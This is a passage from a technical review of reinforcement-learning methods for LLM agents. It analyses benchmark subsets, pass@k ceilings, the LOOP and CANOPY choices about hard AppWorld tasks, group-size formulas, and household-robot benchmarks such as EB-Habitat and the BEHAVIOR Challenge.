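| Language Rearrangement | Qwen3-4B | Standard training set | 100 | New houses only |
| AndroidWorld (phone control) | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 26 | 30 | Without visual questions and some very hard tasks |
| Coding | Qwen3-4B | 606 | 228 | Hard problems only |

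Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues kept only AppWorld's easiest tier because even those tasks were challenging for the models they trained. The 36 training tasks make up 12 of the 30 released training scenarios. The 57 test tasks are the whole easiest tier of Test-Normal, but only about a tenth of AppWorld's 585 test tasks. None come from Test-Challenge, so the results don't measure how well the agents cope with unseen apps. The 16-turn limit suits easy tasks but would probably be too low for many of the harder ones.

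Apple's 2026 exploration study applied no difficulty filter to Language Rearrangement. But it tested only in new houses, so it left out all nine test sets with new wordings or goals, including those on which LLaRP, the benchmark's original agent, did worst.

For AndroidWorld, Apple's researchers started with 115 tasks and removed those that involve answering a question about what is on the screen. They then removed some of the tasks that Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model 24 times as large as the one they trained, had never solved. A small model would be unlikely to learn much from such tasks. They list the remaining 56 tasks by name, so others can use the same set, but they don't explain how they chose which unsolved tasks to remove.

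*Succeed or Learn Slowly* (2025) also uses a subset of AndroidWorld, keeping 80 of its 116 tasks. It leaves out questions, tasks that need free-form actions such as drawing, and tasks that its step-by-step success check would make trivial. Most of the dropped tasks are easy, so the subset is harder than the full benchmark. A score on one study's subset is therefore a poor guide to the score on the other's, even though both studies call the benchmark AndroidWorld.

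AndroidWorld's test tasks are also less new than described. Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues list four test apps as unseen: System, Retro, Clock and Camera. But one training task is to create a playlist in Retro. Another is to turn off wifi and turn on Bluetooth, which are two separate tasks in the System test.

The coding problems come from *LeetCodeDataset* (Xia, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 2,869 problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues report using 606 hard problems for training and 228 for testing, but the collection has only 686 hard problems, which would leave at most about 80 for testing. The 228 may be a version of Xia and colleagues' own test set, which has 256 problems of all difficulties. If so, the coding test would include easy and medium problems too. This makes the scores harder to interpret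 but doesn't affect the comparison between methods, since all were tested on the same problems.

For their detailed analysis, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues narrowed the hard coding problems further to the 144 that Qwen3-4B had failed in all 256 attempts. They trained the larger Qwen3-8B on these problems because it learned more efficiently. The filter therefore doesn't show that Qwen3-8B was unable to solve the problems before training, and even Qwen3-4B might solve some of them with more attempts.

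The AppWorld and AndroidWorld filters remove hard tasks, while the coding filters remove easy ones. Both kinds of filter seem intended to leave tasks on which a small model has room to improve. Filtering by difficulty can therefore make a score higher or lower than it would be on the full benchmark. An AppWorld score on the easiest tier is almost certainly higher. A score on only the hard coding problems would be much lower, since GPT-4o solved 81% of the easy problems in Xia and colleagues' test and 10% of the hard ones.

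### Results on unseen tasks

The table gives single-attempt success rates on the test tasks. The figures after ± are standard errors over three training runs.

| Environment | Base model | Standard training | SGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, easiest tier | 47.8% | 49.3% ± 5.0 | 66.6% ± 2.9 |
| Language Rearrangement, new houses | 42.6% | 46.0% ± 0.4 | 60.8% ± 0.6 |
| AndroidWorld, selected tasks | 16.7% | 21.9% ± 0.3 | 36.7% ± 1.3 |
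| Coding | 13.5% | 22.0% ± 0.3 | 29.2% ± 0.7 |

SGE did best in all four environments. It beat standard training by about 15 points or more in three of them and by 7 points in coding.

In AppWorld, standard training gained 1.5 points, well within its standard error, so it may not have helped at all on unseen tasks. SGE gained 19 points over the base model, or about 11 of the 57 tasks. The size of this gain is quite uncertain with so few tasks, but similar gains in the other environments make it unlikely that the advantage is just luck.

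The absolute AppWorld score is not especially high. On the same 57 tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 84.2% and DeepSeek-V3 89.5% in Wang and colleagues' plain agent without AppWorld training, though both are far larger models and had up to 40 turns. The trained Qwen3-14B in *Explore More, Drift Less* reached 86.9% on all three tiers of Test-Normal. That study kept the hardest training tasks, but it also used a larger model and allowed many more turns, so the difference doesn't show that dropping those tasks was a mistake.

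SGE's result is therefore best read as a gain for small models on a selected subset of tasks. It gives little indication of how the same agent would score on all of AppWorld or Language Rearrangement.

### Why 60.8% can't be compared with LLaRP's 96%

LLaRP solved 96% of the episodes in new houses in 2023, and the SGE agent solved 60.8% in 2026. Both figures come from the same kind of test, with new houses and familiar instructions. But the two agents had quite different jobs:

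| | LLaRP | SGE agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it observes | Camera images from the whole episode | A sentence about what the robot is holding and facing |
| How it acts | Picks one of 70 skills from a fixed menu | Writes a strategy and then an action |
| Rewards in training | For the goal and for subgoals | For the goal only |
| What it trains | Two small modules around a frozen 7-billion-parameter model | All of a 4-billion-parameter model |

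The text observations name the objects, so the agent doesn't have to recognise an apple by sight. But they mention only objects right in front of the robot, whereas a camera may show an apple across the room. The SGE agent's prompt contains its past actions and the current observation, but apparently not the earlier observations. If so, an agent that passed a pear three turns ago may have no record of where the pear was.

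Rewards for subgoals probably helped LLaRP a great deal. The SGE agent received no reward for picking up the right object if it then failed to deliver it. Omitting subgoal rewards was deliberate, since the study is about learning from rare successes, but it makes the task much harder to learn.

LLaRP probably also had far more practice. It trained for 200 million steps, while the SGE agent collected 512 episodes per model update, or at most about 16,000 steps if the usual 32-step limit applied. The agents in the coding test trained for 1,000 updates. If the household training was about as long, the SGE agent practiced for at most about 16 million steps, less than a tenth of LLaRP's total.

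LLaRP's results also show that the score is sensitive to the rules. When Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues trained it without the two lenient rules on invalid actions and stopping, it solved only 61% of the episodes in new houses, though this stricter training was unfinished. That score is almost the same as SGE's, but only by coincidence.

The 60.8% is still useful beside the 46.0% from standard training, because those two agents had the same model, observations and rewards.

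### The pass@k ceiling

Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues kept doubling the number of attempts until the base model's pass@k stopped rising, and used that level as an estimate of everything the model could already do. If training only makes a model more reliable, its single-attempt success rate can approach this level but not exceed it.

The base model solved 69% of the 606 coding problems used for training at least once in 2,048 attempts. SGE reached a single-attempt success rate of 73%, compared with 64% for the best of the other training methods. An agent that could solve only the problems the base model solved would score at most 69%, so at least 4 points of SGE's score, equivalent to about 24 problems, must come from problems the base model never solved in those attempts.

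SGE's single-attempt rate also passed the ceiling in Language Rearrangement. It ended a relative 11% above the ceiling on average across the two environments. It was about 6% above in coding, so it must have been around 16% above in Language Rearrangement.

In AppWorld and AndroidWorld, the trained agents apparently learned to solve some new tasks, since with several attempts per task they solved more than the base model ever had. But they did not solve them reliably enough to raise SGE's single-attempt rate above the ceiling.

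Standard training and a method that rewards less predictable text both stayed below the ceiling in all four environments. A method that rewards unfamiliar outputs, tested only in coding, also stayed below it. Rewarding less predictable text or unfamiliar outputs made the model's wording more varied but didn't solve the remaining problems. SGE, by contrast, produced programs that failed different sets of tests, which suggests that it was trying different approaches.

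This is fairly good evidence that SGE taught the models something new, but it applies only to the training tasks. The agents had practised those tasks repeatedly and reviewed their own failures on them. Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues don't compare the trained agents with the base model's ceiling on unseen tasks. The gain from 47.8% to 66.6% in AppWorld, for example, could come entirely from more reliably solving tasks that the base model sometimes solved.

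The ceiling also depends on how the experimenters sample from the base model. In the coding environment, SGE's mixed temperatures lowered the untrained model's single-attempt success but raised its pass@16. With different settings, the base model may therefore find some solutions that seem to lie beyond the ceiling.

If the base model fails to solve 31% of the 606 coding problems in 2,048 attempts, about 188 remain unsolved. But in the filter for the detailed analysis, only 144 remained unsolved after 256 attempts. More attempts cannot increase the number of unsolved problems, so the two counts probably come from different settings or model versions.

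### Can standard training pass the ceiling too?

*Explore More, Drift Less* cites the Apple study among those arguing that reinforcement learning narrows what a model can do. That description fits the Apple study's findings for standard training better than its findings for SGE. Two other studies from 2026 suggest that even standard training can sometimes extend what a model can do.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions with a search tool. They counted a problem as within a model's ability if the model solved it at least once in 64 attempts. They tested 100 problems in each of the categories below.

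| Kind of problem | Base model | After standard training | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Mathematics without searching | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |

The training didn't include mathematics, so the three gains and three losses there show roughly how much the counts vary by chance. The net gain of four on the dependent searches is small in comparison. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. The two search categories together had ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. So standard training probably expanded what the agent could do, but only slightly. The base model might also have solved some of the new problems with more attempts, since Zhai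 and colleagues stopped at 64 and the Apple study went up to 2,048 in coding.

The number of turns agents are allowed may explain the disagreement. In a more recent comparison, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that agents with standard training outperformed their base models on four interactive benchmarks, even when both had many attempts. But the advantage shrank when the agents had fewer turns, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed.

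To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put a trained Qwen3-4B and its base model in identical situations and compared their next actions. In a coding environment, the trained model did better in only 47% of situations. When they inserted a mistake just beforehand, it did better in 67%. After a mistake, it also went on to finish the task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the base model. Standard training had mainly taught the agent to recover from errors, which uses extra turns.

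The Apple study gave its coding agents two turns, so they could correct a program only once, and gave its AppWorld agents 16. These limits may have kept standard training below the ceiling by leaving agents few chances to recover from mistakes, the skill that standard training improves most. They can't be the whole explanation, because SGE passed the ceiling in coding with the same two turns. Repeating the comparison with more turns would show how much of SGE's lead remains when both agents have time to recover.

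## Should the hardest training tasks be dropped? Two opposite answers

The AppWorld agents in Apple's 2026 exploration study practised only on the easiest tier. Researchers who want a high score on the whole benchmark have to decide whether to include the 18 hardest of its 90 training tasks. LOOP, a training method that Apple published in 2025, left them out. CANOPY, the 2026 method behind *Explore More, Drift Less*, kept them, and its agent scored 6 points lower when trained without them.

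### LOOP: training without the hardest tier

In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on AppWorld with a method called LOOP (from "leave-one-out"). The agent attempts each task six times, and LOOP compares each attempt's reward with the average of the other five. The reward is the share of a task's tests that pass, so a failed attempt can earn partial credit.

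Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained on the 24 scenarios in tiers 1 and 2 and dropped the six in tier 3. The training command in their published code, Apple's *ml-loop*, applies the same filter. They give their reason in one sentence, without figures. CANOPY's developers take it to mean that the hardest tasks were harmful, but a reader can't tell how large the harm was or how many runs showed it.

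The tasks that the filter dropped seem to have been solvable. When sampled repeatedly, the base model solved 87 of the 90 training tasks at least once. The three it never solved belong to one scenario in the tiers that the filter kept, so it solved all 18 dropped tasks at least once.

According to the figures that *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* reproduces, training still raised the model's TGC from 39.2% to 71.3% on Test-Normal and from 21.0% to 45.7% on Test-Challenge. OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 61.9% and 36.7%.

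Through training, the agent learned to consult the API documentation, make fewer unwarranted assumptions, invent less information and recover from setbacks. Before training, the same model lacked these habits in the Venmo task, where it invented an access token. An agent can practise them all on easy tasks, because those also involve logging in and reading documentation. This may be why the agent coped without training on the hardest tier.

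The agent solved some of the hardest test tasks, those in tier 3, without having trained on that tier. Test-Normal has 57 tasks in tier 1, 48 in tier 2 and 63 in tier 3, and a score of 71.3% is about 120 tasks. Even if the agent solved all 105 tasks in the easier tiers, it must also have solved about 15 in tier 3, so it solved at least roughly a quarter of that tier.

### The chance that a group is useful

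*Explore More, Drift Less* offers a different explanation for LOOP's experience, which is that the hard tasks were fine and the agent had too few attempts at them. The argument starts from rollout groups. Suppose that the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and that each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. All n attempts succeed with probability pⁿ, and all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Neither kind of group teaches the model anything. The chance of a useful group, with at least one success and one failure, is what remains:

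P = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | 6 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 8% | 15% | 28% |
| 5% | 26% | 34% | 56% | 81% |
| 20% | 74% | 83% | 97% | over 99% |
| 50% | 97% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a task the model solves 95% of the time has the same chances as one it solves 5% of the time. Tasks aren't useful before the model can do them at all, and they stop being useful once it has mastered them.

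For rarely solved tasks, a larger group helps mainly because it contains more attempts. Four groups of eight attempts are as likely to include at least one success as one group of 32, so the formula doesn't mean that large groups find successes more efficiently.

### What a lone success does to the update

Group size also affects how much weight each attempt gets. CANOPY uses GRPO's rule, which subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt.

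If k of the n attempts succeed, the average reward is k/n and the standard deviation is √(k(n − k))/n. The advantages are therefore

success: (1 − k/n) / (√(k(n − k))/n) = √((n − k)/k)

failure: −√(k/(n − k))

With a single success, k = 1, so the success gets √(n − 1) and each failure gets −1/√(n − 1). In a group of eight, that is 2.65 for the success and −0.38 for each failure, so the success counts seven times as much as any one failure. The seven failures together have the same total weight as the success, but they are different attempts, so their individual quirks partly cancel out. The quirks of the single success have nothing to cancel them. If that attempt read only the first page of contacts, and this worked because the user has few, training reinforces that habit too.

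CANOPY argues that hard tasks could appear harmful because their training signal is usually absent and occasionally very strong. Larger groups would then make training steadier, because more of the useful groups would contain several successes. This is true, but the effect is smaller than the paper suggests. It says that lone successes become a small fraction of the useful groups. When the success rate is 5%, however, groups with only one success make up 83% of the useful groups of eight and still 40% of the useful groups of 32. A lone success also has a larger advantage in a group of 32 (5.57) than in a group of eight.

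This account also has a problem when applied to LOOP, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With one full success and five attempts that earn nothing, the success gets an advantage of 1 and each failure gets −0.2, however rare the success was. LOOP's groups are also less likely to give no training signal, because six failed attempts can earn different amounts of partial credit. So the formula and the √(n − 1) result describe CANOPY's own training better than they describe LOOP, which they are supposed to explain.

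Partial credit could have caused a different problem. In the task about requesting money for a work dinner, one test checks that the agent hasn't edited or deleted any existing request, so an agent that sends no requests passes it. On a task that the agent almost never completes, most of the reward differences would come from such partial results, and some of these may not lead toward completing the task. CANOPY's developers make a similar criticism of partial credit. They also cite *Group Verification-based Policy Optimization for Interactive Coding Agents* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) as one of the papers that reported harm from hard tasks. That paper's remedy was to use feedback such as failed code to judge individual steps.

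### CANOPY: 32 attempts at every task

CANOPY suggests measuring how often the base model solves the hardest tasks, then using the formula to choose the group size. For a success rate of 5% and an 80% chance of a useful group, this gives about 32 attempts. CANOPY uses 32 but doesn't report the measured success rate, so the 5% is best read as an illustration.

Qwen3-14B trained on all 90 tasks. At each step it attempted every task 32 times, or 2,880 attempts per update. After 90 steps it had made 259,200 attempts, while Apple's published command for LOOP allows at most 48,000.

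The rest of CANOPY is meant to keep the model stable while it practises the same 90 tasks repeatedly. Only attempts that pass every test earn a reward. CANOPY uses each batch of attempts for only one update, so the model always learns from its current behaviour. A small penalty helps keep the model close to the base model, and long attempts count in proportion to their length.

This training produced the leaderboard scores of 86.9% on Test-Normal and 67.6% on Test-Challenge. Its records fit the formula's prediction about mastered tasks particularly well. Groups in which every attempt failed disappeared within about ten steps. After that, more and more groups contained only successes, but the hardest tier kept producing groups with both successes and failures long after the other two tiers had stopped.

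This suggests that hard tasks are mostly useful later in training. When the model solves an easy task 99% of the time, only 28% of its groups of 32 attempts contain a failure. On a harder task that it solves 90% of the time, 97% of groups contain both successes and failures. Without the hardest tier, the agent would have run out of things to learn sooner.

To measure each part's contribution, the developers changed one setting at a time and retrained from scratch. The scores average four attempts per task on Test-Normal, with the smaller budget of 50 turns.

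| Change | Score | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | |
| Partial credit for passing some tests | 77.7% | 1.8 |
| Equal weight for long and short attempts | 74.1% | 5.4 |
| No tasks from the hardest tier | 73.5% | 6.0 |
| No penalty for moving away from the base model | 72.5% | 7.0 |
| Groups of 8 instead of 32 | 63.1% | 16.4 |
| Two smaller updates per batch instead of one | 62.1% | 17.4 |

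### How far the ablations support the explanation

Each row comes from a single training run. The developers estimate that randomness in testing adds an error of about half a point to each score, much less than the 6.0-point loss. But they didn't measure how much scores vary between training runs. In Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues' AppWorld experiment, three runs of standard training had a standard error of 5.0 points, which implies that single runs typically differed from their average by about 9 points. That experiment used a smaller model and only 57 test tasks, so CANOPY's runs probably vary less. Still, one run with the hardest tier and one without it are weak evidence for a 6-point effect.

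Dropping the hardest tier also removes a fifth of the training tasks and, if the group size stayed at 32, a fifth of the attempts. A run that dropped 18 randomly chosen tasks instead would show how much of the loss comes from having less to train on.

The 16.4-point loss with groups of eight has a similar problem, as its developers point out. That run made only a quarter as many attempts as the full method over the same 90 steps. The developers call a comparison with equal numbers of attempts the most important open check on their central claim. The run also seems to have been at an earlier stage of learning, since its average training reward had reached 0.93, compared with nearly 1.00 for the full method. Small groups don't necessarily lead to poor results. LOOP did better than this run with groups of six and fewer attempts in total, though it started from a stronger model and used partial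 credit.

The experiment that would settle the dispute is missing. CANOPY's developers claim that the same hard tasks do harm in small groups and help in large ones. Testing this takes four runs:

| | Hardest tier kept | Hardest tier dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of 32 | 79.5% | 73.5% |
| Groups of 8 | 63.1% | not run |

If the missing run scored above 63.1%, hard tasks would hurt training with small groups, and LOOP's choice would make sense for its budget. If it scored lower, hard tasks would help at both group sizes. The existing runs suggest that hard tasks help when the agent gets many attempts, but they can't explain LOOP's finding.

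The developers also didn't test partial credit with groups of eight. It lowered the score by 1.8 points with groups of 32, but it should matter least there because groups in which every attempt fails soon disappear.

Other researchers' results don't fill these gaps either. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* reports scores of 69.2% on Test-Normal and 40.7% on Test-Challenge after training the same base model as LOOP with a very similar method. It describes its training data only as AppWorld's training set. If that included the hardest tier, keeping it made little difference on Test-Normal, but the method also differed from LOOP in how it reused attempts.

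### Did training go beyond what resampling can reach?

CANOPY's developers also make the stronger claim that training gave the model abilities that no amount of resampling the base model would reveal. Their evidence is that the trained agent solved 86.9% of Test-Normal in one attempt per task, while the base model solved 58.9% in four attempts. On Test-Challenge, the figures are 67.6% and 37.7%.

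Four attempts are far too few for this conclusion. If the base model solves a task 5% of the time, it has an 81% chance of failing all four attempts, but less than a 1% chance of failing 100. The base model's scores were still rising steeply, from 32.4% with one attempt to 58.9% with four. The Apple exploration study allowed its base model up to 2,048 attempts in coding. With repeated sampling, LOOP's base model solved 97% of its AppWorld training tasks. That was a different model on different tasks, but it shows how much a model can sometimes do on AppWorld before any training there.

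The margin is even weaker in CANOPY's second experiment, which applied the same principles to SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair bugs in real software projects. Qwen3.5-9B was trained on other projects, with groups of 16. Its average success rate rose from 31.3% to 47.9%, only 4 points above the 43.8% that the base model reached in four attempts. The base model could easily close that gap with a few more attempts.

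The trained AppWorld agent is certainly much more reliable than the base model, and it may well have learned to do some tasks that the base model can't. Sampling the base model a few hundred times on the tasks it failed would be a fair test of whether the agent has learned new tasks.

### Starting partway through a task

Researchers can also make hard tasks easier instead of dropping them or making more attempts. In *Where to Start, How to Move*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026) did this by letting the agent start near the end. They replay the first part of a successful run in the environment, then let the agent finish the task. The agent sees what has happened so far but not the remaining steps of the successful run.

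If a task takes 30 steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task about 4% of the time, and half of its groups of 16 attempts contain no success. Starting the agent six steps from the end raises its success rate to 53% and makes nearly every group useful.

The starting point has to move as the agent improves, or the agent would never practise the beginning of the task. Under the simplest rule, the starting point moves earlier after at least 12 successes in a group of 16, and later after one success or none. A more complex rule keeps a record for each task and starting point, and favours starting points where the formula above predicts a mixture of successes and failures. All final tests start from the beginning, without help.

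Kim and colleagues ran most of their comparisons on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly over several requests. The scores below are averages of three attempts per task.

| Training method | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always from the beginning (GRPO) | 22.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| From the beginning, replacing useless groups (DAPO) | 19.7% | 42.0% | 58.7% |
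| Partway, random starting points | 29.0% | 56.7% | 56.0% |
| Partway, points chosen with the formula | 30.0% | 60.0% | 60.7% |

DAPO's results show that when useless groups are discarded, their replacements also start from the beginning and can fail just as often. Here, the replacements also counted toward the same total number of attempts. Choosing starting points with the formula gave the best score for every model, although random starting points achieved much of the gain for the smallest model.

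On AppWorld, Kim and colleagues tested only the simpler rule, with Qwen3-8B. The rule scored 47.2% on Test-Normal and 22.3% on Test-Challenge, compared with 43.1% and 20.9% for GRPO. It also needed about 21% less computing time, because the agent had shorter stretches to complete. They didn't repeat any training runs, so the differences of a few points could be chance.

The method needs a successful run of each task to replay. On AppWorld, LOOP's base model produced at least one for nearly every training task through repeated sampling, including every task in the hardest tier.

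### Hard for which model?

In training, how often the model being trained succeeds at a task matters more than the task's tier label. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), smaller models trained on tiers 1 and 2 with LOOP's main settings each solved at most one of the 63 tasks (1.6%) in the hardest tier of Test-Normal. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 solved 41% to 46% of the same tier without any AppWorld training.

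These success rates lead to opposite decisions. At 1.6%, only 9% of groups of six would be useful, and it would take about 100 attempts per group to raise this to 80%. Dropping the tier is then a reasonable way to save computing time, at least early on. At 44%, 96% of groups of six would be useful, and a team that dropped the tier would lose some of its best training material. (An average can hide large differences between tasks, so it is better to measure each task separately.)

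Studies of single-answer problems, mostly in mathematics, seem to disagree in the same way as LOOP and CANOPY. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned more when the researchers left out the two hardest of five levels. It even did better on level 4 problems, which it had never practised, scoring 29.0% rather than 24.9%. A model trained on an equally small random selection, a control that CANOPY's comparison lacks, did worse than both, so the benefit didn't come from having fewer problems.

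*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) reports the reverse, finding that training on hard problems often beat training on easy ones by more than 30 points. But the model must have been solving these "hard" problems fairly often, because in one model's training, 55% of the steps on them had mixed results, compared with 21% on easy ones.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained three mathematics models on problems sorted by how often the model solved them. Training on problems the model solved only some of the time gave the best average scores, slightly ahead of training on the full set. Training only on the hardest group, which the model mostly could not solve, lowered the averages by between 1 and 11 points.

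Dropping the hardest tasks helps when the model almost never solves them and the team can't run enough attempts to get some successes. If the model does solve them now and then, as LOOP's base model did with all 18 dropped tasks, the problem may be too few attempts rather than the tasks themselves. The decision is also worth revisiting during training. In CANOPY's run, groups in which every attempt failed had disappeared after about a ninth of the training, so a filter based on the base model's failures would have removed tasks that soon became useful.

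The choice also depends on available compute. CANOPY's main run used 64 GPUs for 42 hours, whereas Apple designed its published LOOP command for a single machine with eight GPUs. On that machine, six attempts at each of 72 tasks may well be a better use of the time than 32 attempts at each of 90.

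## Household tasks for general multimodal models and for physical control

Most agents tested in Language Rearrangement had trained on its tasks, and all used its ready-made skills. Two other benchmarks each change one of these conditions. EB-Habitat keeps the skills but tests general multimodal models, which accept images as well as text and have had no training on the tasks. BEHAVIOR-1K removes the skills, so the agent has to move the robot's base, arms and grippers itself.

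### EB-Habitat

EB-Habitat is one of four environments in *EmbodiedBench*. Its developers merged Language Rearrangement's ten test sets into six subsets named after abilities and drew 50 tasks from each. For EB-ALFRED, their other household environment, they sorted tasks by the length of a reference solution and rewrote unclear instructions, but they describe no difficulty filter for EB-Habitat. Its "long horizon" tasks are therefore not always long. For example, a request for "all the apples" takes no extra steps if the house has only one.

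At each turn, the model gets the instruction, the current camera image, the list of skills, some worked examples, and its past actions with messages about any that failed. It can plan several skills at once and plans again if one fails.

In the table below, the LLaRP column averages that agent's published scores on the matching original sets, so it allows only a rough comparison.

| Subset | Original test sets | LLaRP | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4o without images |
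|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | New houses, rephrasing, novel objects | 94% | 96% | 86% | 82% |
| Common sense | Context | 34% | 68% | 44% | 52% |
| Complex instruction | Conditionals, irrelevant text | 36% | 78% | 56% | 58% |
| Visual appearance | Descriptions | 26% | 70% | 68% | 74% |
| Spatial awareness | Spatial relations | 8% | 38% | 36% | 34% |
| Long horizon | Three objects, all of an object | 24% | 58% | 64% | 36% |
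| Average | | 37% | 68% | 59% | 56% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score of the 19 models tested. It did about as well as LLaRP, which was trained for 200 million steps, on the base tasks, and scored at least twice as high as LLaRP on every other subset. This fits the suspicion that LLaRP makes poor use of the knowledge in its language model, though Claude also had the worked examples and error messages.

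*EmbodiedBench* concludes that long-horizon tasks are the hardest. That is true for many of the weaker models, such as GPT-4o-mini, which scored 14% on them. But the two models in the table scored lower on spatial relations, where no model scored above 38%.

Removing the images lowered GPT-4o's average by only 3 points and raised GPT-4o-mini's by 4. On the "visual appearance" subset, GPT-4o did slightly better without images. That difference is only three tasks and could be chance, but the result shows that the subset hardly tests vision. A model can often guess the object from the description alone and then search for it without images.

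Without images, GPT-4o's average changed little, but it solved 14 fewer of the 50 long-horizon tasks. A model searching for three objects without images probably reaches EB-Habitat's limit on steps or invalid actions.

Images matter much more when the model controls movement directly. In EB-Navigation, where the model moves and turns in small steps, GPT-4o's score fell from 57.7% to 17.4% without images. In EB-Manipulation, where it positions a robot arm, the score fell from 28.9% to 16.2%.

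These scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and current models would almost certainly do better. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) finds that a strong harness, worked examples and enough steps can bring many separate robotics benchmarks close to saturation. EB-Habitat has received less attention, and the 2026 EmbodiedBench Challenge uses EB-ALFRED and EB-Navigation instead. *Multi-scale Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Evolving Environments* (2026) tests on only the last 15 tasks of each EB-Habitat subset and keeps the rest for training and worked examples. Its scores therefore cover 90 tasks and aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

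### BEHAVIOR-1K and its challenges

*BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024) introduced 1,000 everyday activities, which its developers chose using a survey of people's needs. Its simulator, OmniGibson, models liquids and flexible materials. Sixty people rated the realism of images from several simulators, and OmniGibson scored significantly higher than the rest. Habitat 2.0, the simulator behind Language Rearrangement, averaged 1.7 out of 5.

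The BEHAVIOR Challenge is a yearly competition. The 2026 edition uses 100 activities in seven homes, up from 50 activities in three homes in 2025. Entrants receive 20,000 demonstrations, 200 for each activity, in which people operate the simulated robot remotely. The robot has a wheeled base, a bending torso, two arms with grippers, and cameras on its head and both wrists.

*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that a demonstration lasts about 352 seconds on average. An agent gets 1.5 times the average human time for the activity, and the simulator takes 30 commands per second. This allows about 15,800 commands for an average activity, compared with at most 32 choices in Language Rearrangement.

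The ranking uses a partial-credit measure called the Q-score:

Q = goal conditions met / all goal conditions

If an activity requires four items in the fridge and the robot stores three, the robot scores 0.75. The attempt doesn't count as a full success, which the organisers report separately. If the goal can be met in several ways, the score uses the one closest to the final state.

The test uses the same activities and homes as the demonstrations and mainly differs in where the robot and objects start. BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* reserves 20 hidden starting arrangements per activity for the final evaluation. But according to a BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) update, the organisers planned to run only the top few entries on them because computing power was limited. The other teams' scores come from their own tests on public arrangements.

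An agent that controls its own arms can fail when an object is in a new position. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes an activity in which a robot cooks bacon. The team's 2025 agent had a Q-score of 0.757 on it, and their 2026 agent scored 0. In seven of the ten test arrangements, the bacon tray was on a lower fridge shelf, about 41 cm lower than in every demonstration. The lower shelf can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also failed in the other three. In Language Rearrangement, shelf height would make no difference to the "pick up" skill.

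The challenge also barely tests language. Larchenko and colleagues trained a model that receives a learned code for each of the 100 activities instead of an instruction, so it could not accept any new request. It still had a Q-score of 0.392 across all the activities.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 winner had a Q-score of 0.260 on the hidden test and completed 12.4% of episodes in full, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*. The 2026 winner, a team called The North Star, reached 0.683 and 48.2%. Robots also got further in the episodes they failed. Since each full success contributes 1 to the average, the 2026 winner's failed episodes must have met about 39% of their goal conditions:

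(0.683 − 0.482) / (1 − 0.482) = 0.39

The same calculation gives 16% for the 2025 winner.

Scores also rose on the 50 activities from 2025, so the new activities don't explain the improvement. He et al., who came second in 2026 with 0.615 and 41.2%, reached 0.588 on those 50 in their own tests. The 2025 winner reached 0.261 on public arrangements, even though the time limit was then twice the human average rather than 1.5 times.

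Their agent uses a 16-billion-parameter model that predicts upcoming video along with the robot's next movements. After training on all 100 activities, the model had a Q-score of 0.434. The team then trained a small add-on for each of 17 groups of activities, which raised the score to 0.494. They put activities that start in the same room in different groups because these look alike at first. Add-ons for picking, placing, opening and closing, and settings chosen for individual activities, raised the score to 0.613. Entrants can do such tuning only because they know every test activity in advance.

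Choosing the best attempts afterwards would have inflated the result much more. When He and colleagues took the best result for each arrangement from all their past evaluations, the full success rate rose from 40.9% to 79.5%. As with pass@k, achieving this rate in practice would require a way to tell which attempt worked. The organisers forbid entrants from submitting results assembled this way.

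A system's public and hidden scores can also differ. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), Shanghai Jiao Tong University's AutoLab and the company Anyverse Dynamics report a public Q-score of 0.641 for their system, A²-MEAS. An entry with that name from a team called Anyverse scored 0.498 on the hidden test. These may have been different versions of the system, so the lower score isn't clear evidence of overfitting to the public arrangements. The public and hidden scores for He and colleagues were almost identical.

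### Why the robots fail

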